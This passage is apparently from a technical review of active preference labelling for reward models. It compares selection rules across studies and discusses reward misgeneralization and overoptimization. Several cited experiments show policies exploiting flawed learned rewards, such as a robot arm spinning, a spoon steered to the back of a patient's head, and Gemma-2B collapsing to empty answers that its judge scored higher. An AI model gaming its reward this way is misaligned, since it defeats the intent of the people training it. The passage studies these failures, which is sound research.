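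Pang and colleagues conclude that close pairs still contain useful information. However, imitation uses the preferred response without comparing it with the rejected one, so the gain could come from good examples rather than the preference labels. Part of the damage may also be specific to DPO, which can make both responses in a close pair less likely. A separate reward model only scores responses, so it would not fail in this way, but it would still learn from the wrong labels. Selecting uncertain pairs can work well with a reward model. The selection methods proposed in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* also helped the reward model choose the best response from several candidates.

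### Labels that outlive the model

Developers replace models more often than they replace expensive labels, so labels chosen for one model often train another. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested how this affects accuracy in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*. They used a linear classifier, a convolutional network and a recurrent network to select texts for labelling, then trained all three on each resulting dataset. The table shows some of the accuracies after they had labelled 20% of the pool, choosing the texts on which the selecting model was most uncertain.

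| Task and model trained | Random labels | Labels it chose itself | Labels chosen by the other two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, recurrent | 67.2% | 67.0% | 65.1%, 65.8% |
| Subjective or objective sentences, recurrent | 86.7% | 87.6% | 86.3%, 85.8% |
| Customer reviews, convolutional | 74.1% | 74.8% | 74.5%, 71.5% |
| Types of question, convolutional | 76.1% | 77.3% | 77.7%, 78.0% |

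In the text-classification results, targeted labels beat random ones in 60.9% of cases when the same model selected and trained on them, but in only 37.5% when a different model trained on them. Most differences were one or two percentage points. The largest losses were on customer reviews, when disagreement among ten recurrent networks determined which reviews to label. A convolutional network trained on those labels reached 65.2%, compared with 74.1% when trained on random labels. But the recurrent network also did worse with those labels than with random ones, so the selection was poor as well as badly matched to the convolutional network.

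Transfer was more successful when the task was to find names of people, places and organizations in text, where targeted labels generally beat random ones even after a change of model. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) found that it is generally reasonable to reuse labels targeted for one pretrained language model to train another, although this fails in some cases. Modern reward models also start from pretrained language models, so this result is probably more relevant to them than the experiments of Lowell and colleagues, which used older designs.

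Results from preference data are mixed on whether labels selected for one model suit another. Gao and colleagues found that language models from different families learned the same pairs in much the same order, which suggests that a pair that is hard for one model is often hard for another. But their larger models could benefit from difficult pairs that hurt smaller ones, so a dataset filtered for a small model may lack labels that would help a larger successor.

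*ActiveUltraFeedback* gathers candidate responses from 30 language models in 12 families, but its choice of pairs depends on output heads attached to one frozen model. A later reward model built on a different base model may be uncertain about other pairs. Developers could test whether this matters by training the new reward model once on the targeted labels and once on an equally large random sample. However, Lowell and colleagues point out that collecting enough random labels for that test uses up the savings that targeting was supposed to provide.

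## Tests of reward accuracy outside the training data

A reward model can correctly rank nearly all new comparisons that resemble its training data and still produce a policy that fails. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks, each on 52,326 comparisons labelled by a program using the true reward. They tested the reward models on held-out comparisons of the same kind, then used the models to train policies.

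| Task | Reward model's held-out accuracy | Policy's success, learned reward | Policy's success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing policy higher than the policy trained on the true reward, so the learned reward was at fault. In the reaching task, fast joint movement happened to correlate with slightly higher reward in the training clips. The policy folded its arm and spun far faster than anything in those clips. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face, and the reward model learned to favour movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The policy then moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

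Held-out accuracy was also a poor predictor of which reward models would fail. Some with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than others trained on less data that reached 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also measured how far learned rewards were from the true reward. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect labels on the training clips, but further from it on the behaviour that policies produced.

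Targeting might help with these failures, and Tien and colleagues suggest active querying as a way to distinguish features that cause reward from those that only correlate with it. But no choice of comparisons would have fixed some of the failures they found. When the reward model had no information about the food, only 4% of feeding attempts succeeded, although a policy trained on the true reward managed 99% with the same limited inputs. The scratching task still went wrong with more data, perfect labels and a larger network. It improved greatly only when the team added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched.

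### Grid tasks with misleading cues

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested whether targeting labels at uncertain cases reduces reward misgeneralization. They built six small grid tasks, each with a cue that usually accompanies the right behaviour. In three of them, the agent must walk to a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the training recordings mostly show agents walking straight to the goal and stopping there, a reward model can learn to reward calm water, and a policy trained on that model can then earn reward by stopping anywhere.

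In the other three tasks, the cue is the position of the goal or the colour of the object to pick up. This cue is reliable in 90% of training levels, but in the test the goal position or colour varies freely. The recordings came from an almost random policy, an expert policy and one in between. At most 10% of the recordings had low returns (total true reward in an episode), so few showed failures that could expose a misleading cue.

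The baseline learned from randomly chosen pairs. Two other methods chose pairs by information gain or by volume removal, the rule that Bıyık and colleagues found prone to selecting near-ties. Chen and colleagues' own method builds a ranked list of recordings, which they call a preference chain:

1. Find the recording whose place in the ranking is expected to reveal most about the reward network's weights.
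2. Ask people to compare it with recordings already in the chain until its place is clear. The network's own guess narrows the search.
3. Add a training label for the new recording against every other recording in the chain.

Each method received 300 answers on the easier tasks and 600 on the harder ones. The chain method used at least half of its answers on randomly chosen pairs and the rest on sorting. The table gives average returns over five runs.

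| Task | Misleading cue | Random pairs | Information gain | Preference chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | Calm water | 12.90 | 7.33 | 18.13 |
| Moving obstacles | Calm water | 7.17 | 5.34 | 11.78 |
| Lava | Calm water | 8.70 | 13.33 | 17.65 |
| Lava, varied goal | Goal position | 3.51 | 3.60 | 7.21 |
| Fetch a key | Colour | 10.60 | 9.93 | 11.52 |
| Go to a door | Door position | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.67 |

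The preference chain had the highest average in five tasks. On the door task every method did badly, with volume removal slightly ahead at 1.68. Information gain on ordinary pairs did worse than random choice in four tasks and better in two.

These averages depend mostly on how many runs learned the cue instead of the goal. On the Lava task, the chain method's runs all scored close to 18, while the random baseline's standard deviation of 12.83 was larger than its average. If a successful run scores 18 and a failed one about 0, one more failure among five runs lowers the average by 3.6 points, so information gain's 4.6-point lead over random choice is equivalent to little more than one failed run. Chen and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.26 for that lead, which means chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time. The chain method's p-values against the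 baseline were between 0.08 and 0.10 on the three water tasks and 0.01 on Lava with a varied goal. Chen and colleagues describe the evidence as not particularly strong.

### Counting failures

To find out which part of the method helped, the team ran 25 seeds of each variant and counted a run as failed if its policy's average return was 10 or less.

| Method | Failed runs out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Random pairs | 6 |
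| Pairs chosen by information gain | 6 |
| Chain, recordings chosen at random | 4 |
| Chain, chosen by information gain, no derived labels | 3 |
| Full preference-chain method | 2 |

Choosing pairs by information gain did not change the number of failures. Adding targeting to the chain reduced failures from four to two, but if the two versions were equally reliable, a gap at least that large in the same direction would appear about a third of the time. Even the fall from six to two has a p-value of 0.08 by the team's calculation, or 0.12 by Fisher's exact test. If the true failure rates are 24% and 8%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level would require about 80 runs of each method.

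The full method also trained on more labels than people supplied. Sorting a chain of 30 recordings by bisection takes at most 119 answers, but the finished ranking provides labels for all 435 possible pairs. On Lava with a varied goal, 600 answers produced 791 labelled training pairs for the chain and 594 for the baseline.

If people answer consistently, the derived labels don't rule out any additional rewards, because a reward model that scores A above B and B above C must already score A above C. But derived labels give the selected recordings more weight in training, since each recording in a chain of 30 appears in 29 comparisons. That could matter when a network would otherwise fit a few informative labels as exceptions. Deriving labels also makes the method more sensitive to mistakes, because one wrong answer can misplace a recording and produce many wrong labels. The experiments used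 little noise, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

Random labeling still failed in some runs with 900 pairs, but with 1,500 its results were about as consistent as the chain method's. The team describes this as ten times the data, but that counts only the chain method's 150 initial pairs. The chain method also used 150 answers for sorting, so random labeling needed five times as many human answers.

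The study scores reward models through the policies trained on them, without first matching the models' accuracy on in-distribution comparisons. A method that only learned faster could therefore also have fewer failures after 300 answers. The benchmark may also understate the benefit of targeting, because its informative cases are not very rare. If a tenth of the recordings come from levels with an unusual goal position, about 114 of 600 random pairs contain at least one of them. Under the identification argument, targeting should have a larger advantage when random selection would find almost no informative cases.

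### Choosing pairs for language models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* compares selection rules on a much larger scale. For each of about 61,000 prompts, 30 language models wrote a response, and the system chose one pair for labelling. Qwen 3, a language model with 235 billion parameters, rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the response with the higher average became the preferred one. On each finished dataset, the team then trained a reward model separate from the ensemble that had selected the pairs.

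The two rules that matter most here use the same estimates differently. Let d be the predicted difference between two responses' scores, and u the combined uncertainty of those scores. The probability that the first response wins then lies between s(d − u) and s(d + u), where s(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The pure-uncertainty rule picks the pair with the widest interval:

s(d + u) − s(d − u)

The other rule picks the pair with the highest upper end, s(d + u), so it favors pairs that would have a large quality gap under optimistic assumptions. Three calculated cases show how the rules differ.

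| Predicted gap d | Uncertainty u | Win probability | Width of interval | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12–88% | 76 points | 88% |
| 2 | 2 | 50–98% | 48 points | 98% |
| 4 | 1 | 95–99% | 4 points | 99% |

The pure-uncertainty rule chooses the first pair, and the optimistic rule chooses the third, whose winner the ensemble already predicts confidently. Uncertainty still affects the optimistic rule's choice, because a larger u raises the upper end.

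The team tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark on which the untrained base model scored 0.290. They also fine-tuned policies with DPO and averaged their gains across four benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general helpfulness. They treated differences below 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for policies as insignificant.

| How the system chose pairs | Reward model's gain | Policy's mean gain | Judge's rating of preferred response | Judge's rating of rejected response |
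|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.278 | 0.046 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Pure uncertainty | 0.297 | 0.016 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.224 | 0.023 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Large optimistic gap | 0.339 | 0.120 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Same two Qwen models every time | 0.100 | 0.137 | 4.5 | 2.9 |

Pure uncertainty's reward models led by 0.019, just short of the threshold, and its policies gained about a third as much as those trained on random pairs. The team attributes this to the responses the rule selected. Recent large models nearly always earned high ratings, so the ensemble's uncertainty about their responses was low. Small, older models were erratic, so the rule chose their responses more often, and even the preferred responses in its dataset were worse than average. The responses in its pairs also differed less in quality, by 0.5 points compared with 1.0 for random pairs and 2.6 for the optimistic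 rule. Larger gaps give a cleaner training signal because near-ties are more often mislabeled.

Double Thompson sampling, which gave the tenfold saving in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments, did worse than random choice on both measures. It found two excellent responses to each prompt, but the models learned little from comparing them. In those earlier experiments, the reward model only had to choose among one small model's responses, which is closer to the method's intended use.

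The optimistic rule may also help by sending confident predictions to the judge, which can expose confident errors that a rule based on disagreement would skip. The study doesn't count how often this happened, so its results can't separate this benefit from the benefit of clearer labels.

### How firm the gains are

The optimistic rule's lead over random choice shrinks when the experiment is repeated. Over five seeds, its reward models gained 0.282 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.011, barely above the 0.278 for random choice. The headline figure of 0.339 is about five standard deviations above the five-seed average, so a lucky seed is unlikely to explain it. The repeated runs may have used different settings.

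Tuning also favoured the active methods. The team tried 12 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one whose reward model scored highest on RewardBench 2 itself, while random choice has no such settings. If all 12 combinations were equally good and results varied with a standard deviation of 0.011, picking the best would add about 0.018 by luck, which is almost all of pure uncertainty's lead over random choice.

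Results on other collections of prompts were mixed for pure uncertainty. The table gives the reward models' gains.

| Prompts | At random | Pure uncertainty | Large optimistic gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.278 | 0.297 | 0.339 |
| Skywork | 0.223 | 0.244 | 0.262 |
| Both of these combined | 0.269 | 0.300 | 0.292 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.360 | 0.306 | 0.383 |

Choosing cases by uncertainty alone did slightly better than choosing them at random on three collections, one of which combines the other two, and clearly worse on the fourth. The resulting policies did worse than those from random choice on all four. The optimistic rule beat random choice on all four, but by only 0.023 on the two largest.

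The policy gains also depended on the training method. Under DPO, the optimistic rule gained 0.120 and random choice gained 0.046. Under two alternatives, IPO (0.126 against 0.123) and SimPO (0.175 against 0.166), the differences were smaller than the variation between seeds. Much of the optimistic rule's advantage for policies may therefore come from how DPO uses clear pairs.

### Why a general benchmark is only a proxy

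RewardBench 2 covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, precise instructions and other skills. A reward model can improve on it by learning more of the patterns in its training data, without handling misleading cues any differently. Detecting misgeneralization requires comparisons in which a cue that predicted the training labels now favours the wrong answer, as well as each reward model's accuracy on random pairs from the original pool. *ActiveUltraFeedback* reports neither, so its gains could reflect faster learning, better generalization or both. Any bias in the judge's ratings would also enter every dataset.

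One result looks like misgeneralization. Pairing the same two Qwen models on every prompt, and always treating the larger one's response as preferred, gave the best DPO policy but by far the worst reward model. The team attributes the poor reward model to the narrow range of responses. A reward model could fit those labels by recognizing the larger model's style, much as a CoinRun agent could succeed by running right, but that cue would help little with responses from other sources. Choosing randomly among 30 models breaks the link between one model's style and the label. That variety helped the reward model far more than selecting uncertain pairs did.

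### Repeated prompts and unfamiliar articles

Selecting comparisons by uncertainty can also produce a narrow dataset, by choosing nearly the same comparison many times. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, examined this with the human comparisons of Reddit summaries that Gleave and Irving had used. The pool's 92,858 comparisons covered only about 14,000 posts, or six to seven per post on average.

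Their system selected 320 comparisons at a time and retrained only after people had labelled the whole batch. If the ensemble's predictions are uncertain for one post, they may be uncertain for several pairs of its summaries. Each pair looks valuable on its own, although labelling the first might remove most of the uncertainty about the others. When the team ranked comparisons by information gain alone, only about 70% of the posts in a batch were distinct, and one post could appear more than ten times.

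Their remedy adds a bonus for unfamiliar prompts. Leaving out constants, the score for a comparison with prompt x is

information gain + β [log D(x) − ψ(n + 1)]

D(x) is twice the distance from x to one of its nearest neighbours in a language model's internal features, so it is larger for unusual prompts. n counts the prompts already selected within D(x)/2 of x. The digamma function ψ makes the bonus shrink as n grows. The first selected neighbour lowers it by β, the second by β/2 and the tenth by β/10. With the team's setting of β = 0.01, the first selected neighbour cancels an information gain of 0.01 nats, or 0.014 bits. The system updates n after each choice within a batch, so it moves to other prompts without waiting for labels.

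The team ran each method five times, with up to 24,000 labels, using an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen seven-billion-parameter language model. They measured average log-likelihood (the usual training loss with its sign reversed) on 50,719 new Reddit comparisons and 2,284 comparisons of news summaries. The training pool contained no news comparisons.

| Selection method | Reddit comparisons | News comparisons |
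|---|---|---|
| Information gain alone | No benefit over random choice | Some improvement over random choice |
| Information gain plus prompt diversity | 33% fewer labels | 68% fewer labels |

The score needed both information gain and the diversity bonus. Without information gain, the system chose varied prompts whose labels would add little information. It selected the same posts repeatedly when the diversity bonus was removed. Replacing epistemic uncertainty with total uncertainty, which includes noise in people's answers, made results much worse. With language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, the combined method still saved 31 to 32% of labels on Reddit, while information gain alone still gave no benefit.

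### A partial pass at equal in-distribution performance

The Reddit and news results come close to a comparison at equal in-distribution accuracy. With the same number of labels, reward models trained on preference comparisons chosen by information gain did about as well on Reddit as those trained on randomly chosen ones, but better on news. Faster learning alone would not explain this difference.

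The combined method's results point the same way. It saved 33% of labels on Reddit and 68% on news, so random choice would need about 1.5 and 3.1 times as many labels to match it. If targeting only sped up learning by a constant factor, that factor would be the same on both sets. However, the factor might be larger early in training than later. If both savings refer to the scores that random choice reached after 24,000 labels, the combined method reached those scores after about 16,000 labels on Reddit and 7,700 on news. The two factors would then describe different stages of training. If the method's advantage on Reddit was also larger early on, the gap between the factors overstates the evidence that targeting does more than speed up learning.

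Another doubt is that log-likelihood depends on a model's confidence as well as on which answer it prefers. Suppose two reward models each pick the right summary 60% of the time. If one always gives its choice a 60% chance and the other always gives its choice a 90% chance, their average penalties are 0.67 and 0.98. Labels on uncertain or varied comparisons might therefore make a reward model more cautious on news articles without making it choose better summaries. Caution is useful if a developer relies on the model's uncertainty, but it would not correct a misleading preference. Reporting accuracy for both sets would show whether the model's choices had changed or only its confidence.

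The news set is also an easy test of generalization. Gleave and Irving's best reward model was almost as accurate on it as on Reddit, and no known cue predicts labels in one set but not the other. Melo and colleagues did not train policies, so their result concerns only the reward model.

### Where the three studies agree

Selecting cases by uncertainty alone was not reliable in any of these studies. It left the number of failures unchanged in the grid tasks, gave mixed results on RewardBench 2, and helped on news summaries but not on Reddit. Each study reports better results for a rule that combines uncertainty with something else: a ranking that gave selected recordings more weight in the grid tasks, a large quality gap between language-model responses, and variety among prompts for summaries.

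These additions address different weaknesses, so evidence for one doesn't support the others. A preference chain can focus a network on informative cases, but it needs reliable answers. A quality gap makes answers more reliable but may miss a subtle distinguishing case. Prompt variety widens coverage but can't supply a case that the pool lacks. Of the three, variety has the best support for improving performance on unfamiliar data, because Melo and colleagues tested on such data and used human labels.

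The studies support the claim that selection rules that include uncertainty can produce reward models that do better on unfamiliar comparisons within a realistic budget. This is narrower than the claim the identification argument makes. Only the grid tasks contained a known misleading cue, and in those tasks, targeting uncertain cases did not by itself stop reward models from learning the cue.

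## Whether better-targeted labels change what the policy does

Labels that improve a reward model do not always improve the policy trained with it. In the *ActiveUltraFeedback* experiments, labels on the most uncertain pairs gave slightly better reward models than random labels, but worse policies. One reason this can happen is that a reward model's accuracy counts every comparison equally, while training pushes the policy towards the outputs that score highest. A few errors among those outputs can therefore harm the policy more than many errors elsewhere.

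A less accurate reward model can lead to much better behaviour. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers are worthless. Reward model A scores those answers highest but ranks all the others correctly, so it is right on 98% of random pairs. Reward model B is right on only 80%, because it confuses answers of similar quality, but it always ranks the worthless ones last. If a system samples 16 answers and delivers the one that A scores highest, it delivers a worthless answer to 15% of prompts. This rises to 47% with 64 samples and 92% with 256. If the system uses B instead, it almost never delivers a worthless answer.

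### Low average error, high regret

Lukas Fluri and colleagues prove a general version of this point in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They measure a policy's regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than the best possible policy. A low enough average error in the reward model on the data distribution guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are data distributions on which a reward model can have error that low and still lead to a policy with high regret.

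An example with two possible answers illustrates both halves of the result. The good answer is worth 1 and makes up 999 in 1,000 training examples, and the harmful answer is worth 0 and makes up the rest. If the reward model scores the good answer correctly but gives the harmful one a 2, its average error is only 0.002. Yet a policy that maximizes this reward always gives the harmful answer, which is the worst possible outcome. To rank the harmful answer above the good one, the reward model must misjudge the difference between them by at least 1 point. This adds the least to the average error, 0.001, when the whole mistake is in the score of the rarer, harmful answer. An average error below 0.001 therefore guarantees the right policy. If the harmful answer were one example in a million, the guarantee would require an error below 0.000001.

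Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training penalizes the policy for moving away from where it started. In the example, the policy gives the harmful answer 0.3% of the time with a penalty strength of 1, but 96% of the time with a strength of 0.1. Even at a strength of 1, the rate would reach 96% if the reward model scored the harmful answer 11. That score would raise the reward model's average error to only 0.011.

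Labels on the harmful answer therefore matter far more than their effect on average accuracy suggests. Targeting would select that answer for labeling only if the ensemble members disagreed about it.

### Overoptimization, then and now

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by a large reward model instead of by people. As they optimized harder against a smaller model, its score kept rising, but quality, as measured by the large model, rose and then fell.

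They described the curves with simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. When a system picks the best of n responses, the gain in true quality is roughly

d(α − βd)

and when it trains the policy with reinforcement learning, the gain is roughly d(α − β log d). Here α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly errors in the reward model eat into the improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n selection reaches its peak gain of 1 point at d = 2, which corresponds to about 150 responses. Halving β would raise the gain from the same 150 responses to 1.5 points and move the peak further out.

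Researchers could test targeting with curves like these. If targeted labels corrected the errors that optimization exploits, policies trained with them would keep improving for longer than policies trained with random labels, even if the two reward models were equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. Bukharin and colleagues saw this pattern in 2025 after adding adversarial examples to the training data, but they did not test ordinary targeting.

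Overoptimization still occurs in recent experiments. *Random Is Hard to Beat* reports an extreme case from 2026, in which Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, learned from the preferences of Beaver, a safety-focused reward model. The table covers 16 sample responses.

| Training step | Average length in characters | Empty responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 0 of 16 |
| 100 | 97 | 1 of 16 |
| 200 | 59 | 10 of 16 |
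| 300 | 4 | 15 of 16 |
| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 |

By the end of training, Beaver scored the trained policy's output higher than the starting model's more than 70% of the time. The judge rewarded empty answers, and labelling more pairs with it would have reinforced the error. Stale data did not cause the problem, because the judge always labelled the policy's latest outputs.

### Asking about what the policy does

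If some errors matter much more than others, developers can direct labels at comparisons that affect the policy instead of at those with the highest uncertainty. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the usual approach wastes labels on behaviour the policy no longer produces. They studied PEBBLE, a widely used method for training simulated robots, which draws candidate clips for labelling from stored past behaviour. In a simple navigation task, the clips with the most disagreement among PEBBLE's reward networks usually lay outside the region the current policy visited.

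Their remedy is to choose clips from a smaller pool of recordings. In most tasks they kept only the 10 most recent recordings, compared with PEBBLE's 100, and chose clips from them at random. They used a single reward network, trained the policy more often on recent experience, and cut each labelled pair of clips into many shorter pairs. A program labelled the clips using the true reward. The table gives average returns over five runs.

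| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE, choosing by disagreement | Hu and colleagues' method | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk, 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker walk, 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah run, 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped walk, 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid stand, 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |

The results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 300 for both methods on Quadruped walk. The table combines the effects of three changes, but Hu and colleagues also tested the smaller pool alone on three tasks, where it improved PEBBLE considerably. Performance fell when they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the full store.

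They explain the benefit with a bound on how wrongly training can value the current policy:

value error ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

Here ε is the average reward error on the behaviour the policy currently produces, γ is the discount on future rewards, and α is the error in estimating long-run value from the learned reward. With γ at 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can add up to a value error of 1. The bound covers only the current policy, so it leaves out reward errors on behaviour that policy never produces. But if the reward model overrates some of that behaviour, the next round of training may move the policy towards it.

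These experiments changed the pool as well as the selection rule, so they don't show that disagreement is a poor way to choose among relevant clips. They also concern methods that reuse old behaviour. Systems that label the current policy's outputs as they appear, such as the online training Asghari and colleagues tested, already avoid most of the problem.

### Asking what would change the decision

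In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) choose queries by their effect on which policy looks best. In their introductory example, a robot has only four moves to collect food for a person and doesn't know how the person rates an apple, corn, a cherry and a pear. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn every reward equally well would ask about all four.

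The return of a policy is the sum of the rewards r(s) of all states s, each multiplied by f(s), the number of times the policy is expected to visit that state. The difference between two policies is therefore

Σ [f₁(s) − f₂(s)] r(s)

and any state that both visit equally often drops out. Suppose the variance of the robot's estimate is 4 for the cherry and 1 each for the apple and the corn. Choosing by uncertainty alone would ask about the cherry first, although the answer could not affect the choice of route. The difference between the routes has a variance of 2, all of it from the apple and the corn.

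In larger tasks, the method works in three steps:

1. Draw several plausible rewards from the current estimate and train a policy on each.
2. Find the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer is expected to reveal most about that difference.

Lindner and colleagues tested it on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 simulated ratings of short clips, they trained a policy on the learned reward and measured the policy's regret.

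| How the system chose clips | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Information gain about the choice of policy | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing queries for information gain about the reward did no better than choosing them at random, while choosing them for information about the difference between policies cut regret by about 80%. The second method learned the reward well where it affected the choice of policy and less well elsewhere, so its better policies did not come from a reward model that was more accurate overall.

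The advantage was smaller in other tests. In a driving simulation, the method did only slightly better than ordinary information gain. On eight standard robot tasks with 1,400 comparisons, it learned faster on average but did worse than random choice on a few. The method also needs much more computing because it trains several candidate policies. In the swimming task it took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler methods.

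Lindner and colleagues also note that they designed the method to find a good policy in one environment, so it "might not be best for learning a reward model that generalizes well". In the food example, the robot learns nothing about the pear, so if somebody later opens a path to it, the robot has no basis for deciding whether to take that path. The researchers suggest choosing queries that lead to good policies across a range of environments, which would make a query about the pear worthwhile.

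### Combining relevance with disagreement

*DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines policy relevance with ensemble disagreement. It first samples stored recordings, favouring those the current policy would be likely to produce, as measured by the sum of the log-probabilities of the recorded actions. It never samples recordings with below-average totals. It then cuts the sampled recordings into clips, pairs them, and discards every pair on which all three reward networks predict the same winner. It ranks the remaining pairs by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability that a given clip wins. For example, predictions of 30%, 45% and 80% give a gap of 50 points. Finally, it groups similar pairs and asks for a preference on one pair from each group.

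In a comparison with five other methods, including PEBBLE and the method of Hu and colleagues, DUO did best or nearly best on most of seven simulated robot tasks, with five runs each. On a door-opening task, all the methods ended at a similar level, but DUO needed only about 2,760 labels while the others used almost their whole budget. DUO performed worse when its preference for current behaviour, its uncertainty ranking or its grouping was removed. Choosing cases by disagreement therefore seems to help once the pool contains relevant behaviour, which the earlier comparison by Hu and colleagues could not show.

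DUO uses fewer questions per round, so its labels are spread over a longer period of training, which might explain some of its lead. When Feng and colleagues gave the other methods a similar schedule on one task, those methods improved but stayed behind DUO. In another test, one person answered 150 questions for each of two methods to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg. The robot trained with DUO succeeded in all ten evaluations, while the one trained with PEBBLE could hardly stand. This test is only an illustration, however, because it had a single participant, who already knew the task.

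DUO's filter still misses shared errors, because it discards any pair on which all three networks rank the wrong clip higher, even when the policy constantly produces the behaviour shown.

### A reward that works for only one policy

Concentrating labels on one policy's behaviour can also leave a reward model that is useful only to that policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this by freezing finished reward models and using them to train new policies from random starting weights. The original policy had improved together with the reward model, so it might never have encountered situations where the reward was wrong. A new policy starts out behaving badly and has to find its own way to good behaviour.

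They first used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 2,000 comparisons that a program labelled using the true reward. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of labelling, so that its total training ranged from one million to eight million steps. For each setting, they trained ten reward models, then trained five new policies on each model. Longer training of the original policies improved them but made the new policies worse.

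A difference in the labelled clips may explain this. With eight million steps, nearly all the clips showed behaviour that already earned high reward, whereas with one million they covered a wider range. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the longer-trained reward models had too few examples of the progression from bad to good behaviour to guide a new policy through it. However, longer training did not make new policies worse in a small grid world.

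A second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying in one half, and the original policies mostly stayed there. The comparisons therefore contained little information about the other half, and a single reward network sometimes gave a few cells there very high scores by mistake. Some of the new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. When the team used the average of five reward networks instead, every new policy across 20 seeds did at least as well as the original.

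Averaging several networks can remove such false peaks. As a rough calculation, suppose a network's errors on the 200 outside cells are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the outside cells' correct scores are 2 points below those the best inside cells receive. The highest of the 200 errors is about 2.7 points on average, enough to make some outside cell look best. Averaging five networks with independent errors lowers the highest error to about 1.2 points, which is less than the 2-point gap.

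The system chose its comparisons at random in these experiments, so the improvement came from averaging scores. Targeting could have corrected the same errors only if the pool included clips of situations that the trained policy seldom reached.

The HalfCheetah result is a warning for policy-relevant selection, which deliberately concentrates labels on current behaviour. Hu and colleagues found that a policy sometimes learned faster from their learned reward than from the true reward, possibly because the learned reward suited what that policy needed to learn next. Neither they nor Feng and colleagues trained new policies on their finished reward models. A developer who plans to train a later system on the same reward model needs that test, though one who deploys the policy and discards the reward model may not.

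### Active selection with language models

The robot experiments don't show whether choosing comparisons changes the behaviour of language models, which start with far more knowledge. *Random Is Hard to Beat* compares active and random selection for four models with about two to seven billion parameters. Its experiments used DPO on responses from the current policy, with the same labelling budget for both methods and three runs of each. Reward models and GPT-5-family models replaced human judges.

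The active method first picks prompts on which the policy has high entropy, meaning that the policy gives low probability to the responses it samples. It then picks the response pairs with the largest reward margin. Each response's reward is computed from the ratio of the trained policy's probability for it to the starting model's, and a margin of 3 implies a 95% probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred. The method therefore selects pairs that have a clear predicted winner, even though the prompts are uncertain, and it uses no ensemble. Selecting pairs on which an ensemble's members disagree about the winner might give quite different pairs, so this is evidence about active selection but not a direct test of targeting by disagreement.

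The experiments measure the policy's win rate against the starting model, as scored by the judge in each setting, and the change in its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. A large fall in accuracy would show that the policy had lost general ability while scoring well with the judge. The table shows some of the results, with standard deviations for the accuracy changes.

| Task, model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change in points, random | Accuracy change in points, active |
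|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 ± 0.30 | +0.71 ± 0.17 |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 ± 0.10 | +0.05 ± 0.03 |
| General instructions, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
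| General instructions, Gemma-2B, Skywork | 53.0% | 56.0% | −9.63 ± 17.11 | −9.40 ± 16.83 |

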